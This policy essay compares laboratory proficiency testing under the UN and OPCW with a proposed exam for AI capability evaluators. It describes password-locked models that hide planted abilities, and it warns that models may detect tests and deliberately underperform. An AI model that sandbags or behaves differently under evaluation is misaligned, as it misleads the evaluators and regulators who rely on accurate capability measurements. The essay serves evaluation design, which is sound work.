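The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism provides a way to investigate an alleged biological attack without an inspectorate. Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can then send experts. Governments nominate these experts and the laboratories that analyse samples. The UN used the Mechanism in Syria in 2013, with help from the OPCW and its designated laboratories, but that investigation concerned chemical weapons.

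To investigate an alleged biological attack, the UN Secretary-General would have to rely on laboratories with no shared record of passing proficiency tests. Several countries have tried to make up for this. Germany's Robert Koch Institute runs exercises in which laboratories around the world identify bacteria, viruses or toxins in prepared samples. Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland hosts workshops where nominated laboratories compare their practices and discuss what evidence governments would accept.

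The exercises can reveal a laboratory's weaknesses and help it improve. But they are voluntary, and a government can nominate a laboratory that has never passed one. They also cover only the investigation of an attack, whereas a treaty inspectorate could look for a weapons programme before any attack.

The Mechanism is now in dispute. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries called for a review of its 1989 procedures, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A review could bring in newer laboratory methods. It could also reopen the question of who can start an investigation. The Security Council's permanent members currently cannot veto one.

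The OPCW is extending its tests to toxins such as ricin, which come from living things and fall under both treaties. Between 2016 and 2024 it ran seven exercises and a trial test on biotoxins. OPCW (2026) describes a second trial, on ricin, as another step towards an official test. In October 2026 Britain supported a draft decision to create a network of biotoxin laboratories. This work has taken ten years so far, even with an experienced organiser and chemicals that do not change, and AI evaluators could not wait that long.

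### What an exam for AI evaluators would need

Nobody appears to have set up a proficiency test that grades AI evaluators on how well they find out what a model can do. The joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science come closest, but no institute can fail them.

The organiser would need a reference model with known abilities. To make one, it could write a manual for growing an invented, harmless virus, train a downloadable model on it, and then train the model to withhold this information unless a prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers have already built such "password-locked" models to study elicitation. Since the virus doesn't exist, the manual would be of little use to an attacker, and no other model would have been trained on it. An otherwise identical model that was never trained on the manual could serve as the matrix blank.

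Each institute would receive both models under code names and have 15 days to find seven planted abilities. The organiser should fix the computing budget so that the richest institute doesn't have an advantage. The grades could follow the OPCW's, with an A for finding all seven and supplying prompts and logs that let others reproduce each finding. An institute that reported finding the hidden knowledge in the blank model would probably have mistaken fluent guesses for real answers.

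The exam could also include planted faults. An organiser could hide errors in a set of logs, such as the answer-extraction problem from the Network's maths pilot, add a few wrong answers to the marking key, and see which institutes noticed. The organiser would know the right result exactly, as in chemistry.

Finding a neutral organiser might be easier than finding a body to hold secret biology questions, because nothing in the exam would be dangerous. The OPCW's division of labour would also help. For example, Singapore's institute could run a round in which a Chinese laboratory prepared the models and a British one graded the reports, and different countries could take those roles in the next round.

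The most serious security objection is that the logs would show graders how each institute gets a model to show its full abilities. Governments may not want to teach a rival those techniques. Grading only on the abilities found would protect the techniques, but it would give up the rule that makes the OPCW's grades so informative, which is that an answer counts only if it comes with supporting evidence.

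The pass rule also needs some adapting. The OPCW holds two of these tests a year, so at that pace an institute would need at least a year to complete three. By then it would face quite different models from those it had trained on. An AI exam would have to run more often or count only recent results.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The most important weakness in the comparison with chemistry is that whoever prepares a chemical sample knows what went into it, whereas nobody knows everything an ordinary AI model can do. Evaluators know only what someone has so far got the model to do.

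Planting abilities in a model avoids this problem but makes the test less realistic. A password lock may be easier or harder to get past than whatever keeps an ordinary model from showing its abilities. Recalling an invented manual is also a different skill from troubleshooting a failed experiment. An institute could get an A on every test and still underestimate a new frontier model.

The organiser could use an ordinary model instead and compare the institutes with each other. Proficiency tests in other fields often do this when the true value is unknown. They take the participants' typical result as the reference and give each one a score:

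z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the participant's result, m is the typical result, and s is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score of 3 or more in either direction usually counts as a failure.

Suppose six institutes run the same virology test on the same downloadable model and report 43%, 44%, 45%, 46%, 47% and 58%. The median is 45.5%. If the organiser sets the standard deviation for grading at 4 points, the last institute's z-score is 3.1 and it fails. In chemistry, such a result would probably be a mistake. Here the institute may have found a better prompt, in which case its result was closest to the model's true ability and the other five were too low. Grading this way would reward institutes for agreeing with each other, even if none of them had tried hard to find out what the model can do.

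A better rule would be to accept the high score if another institute, using the same prompts and settings, also got about 58% on fresh questions. But no log could prove that the model couldn't score 70%. An exam is therefore a much better test of an institute's claim that a model can do something than of its claim that a model can't, and a developer would need the second claim to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards.

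China's standards committee has warned that models can also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas the chemicals in a soil sample do not change in response to testing. An institute might do well on the planted models but still be misled by one that deliberately underperforms.

Even a perfect exam would test only how well evaluators measure. If two laboratories find sarin in a soil sample, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes clear why that matters, but AI evaluators have not yet agreed on a score that should cause alarm. The exam could still help a regulator decide whose measurements to believe. The EU's AI Office, which is working out who counts as a qualified independent evaluator, could accept a good record on the exam as evidence of skill. That would give institutes and companies a practical reason to take part.
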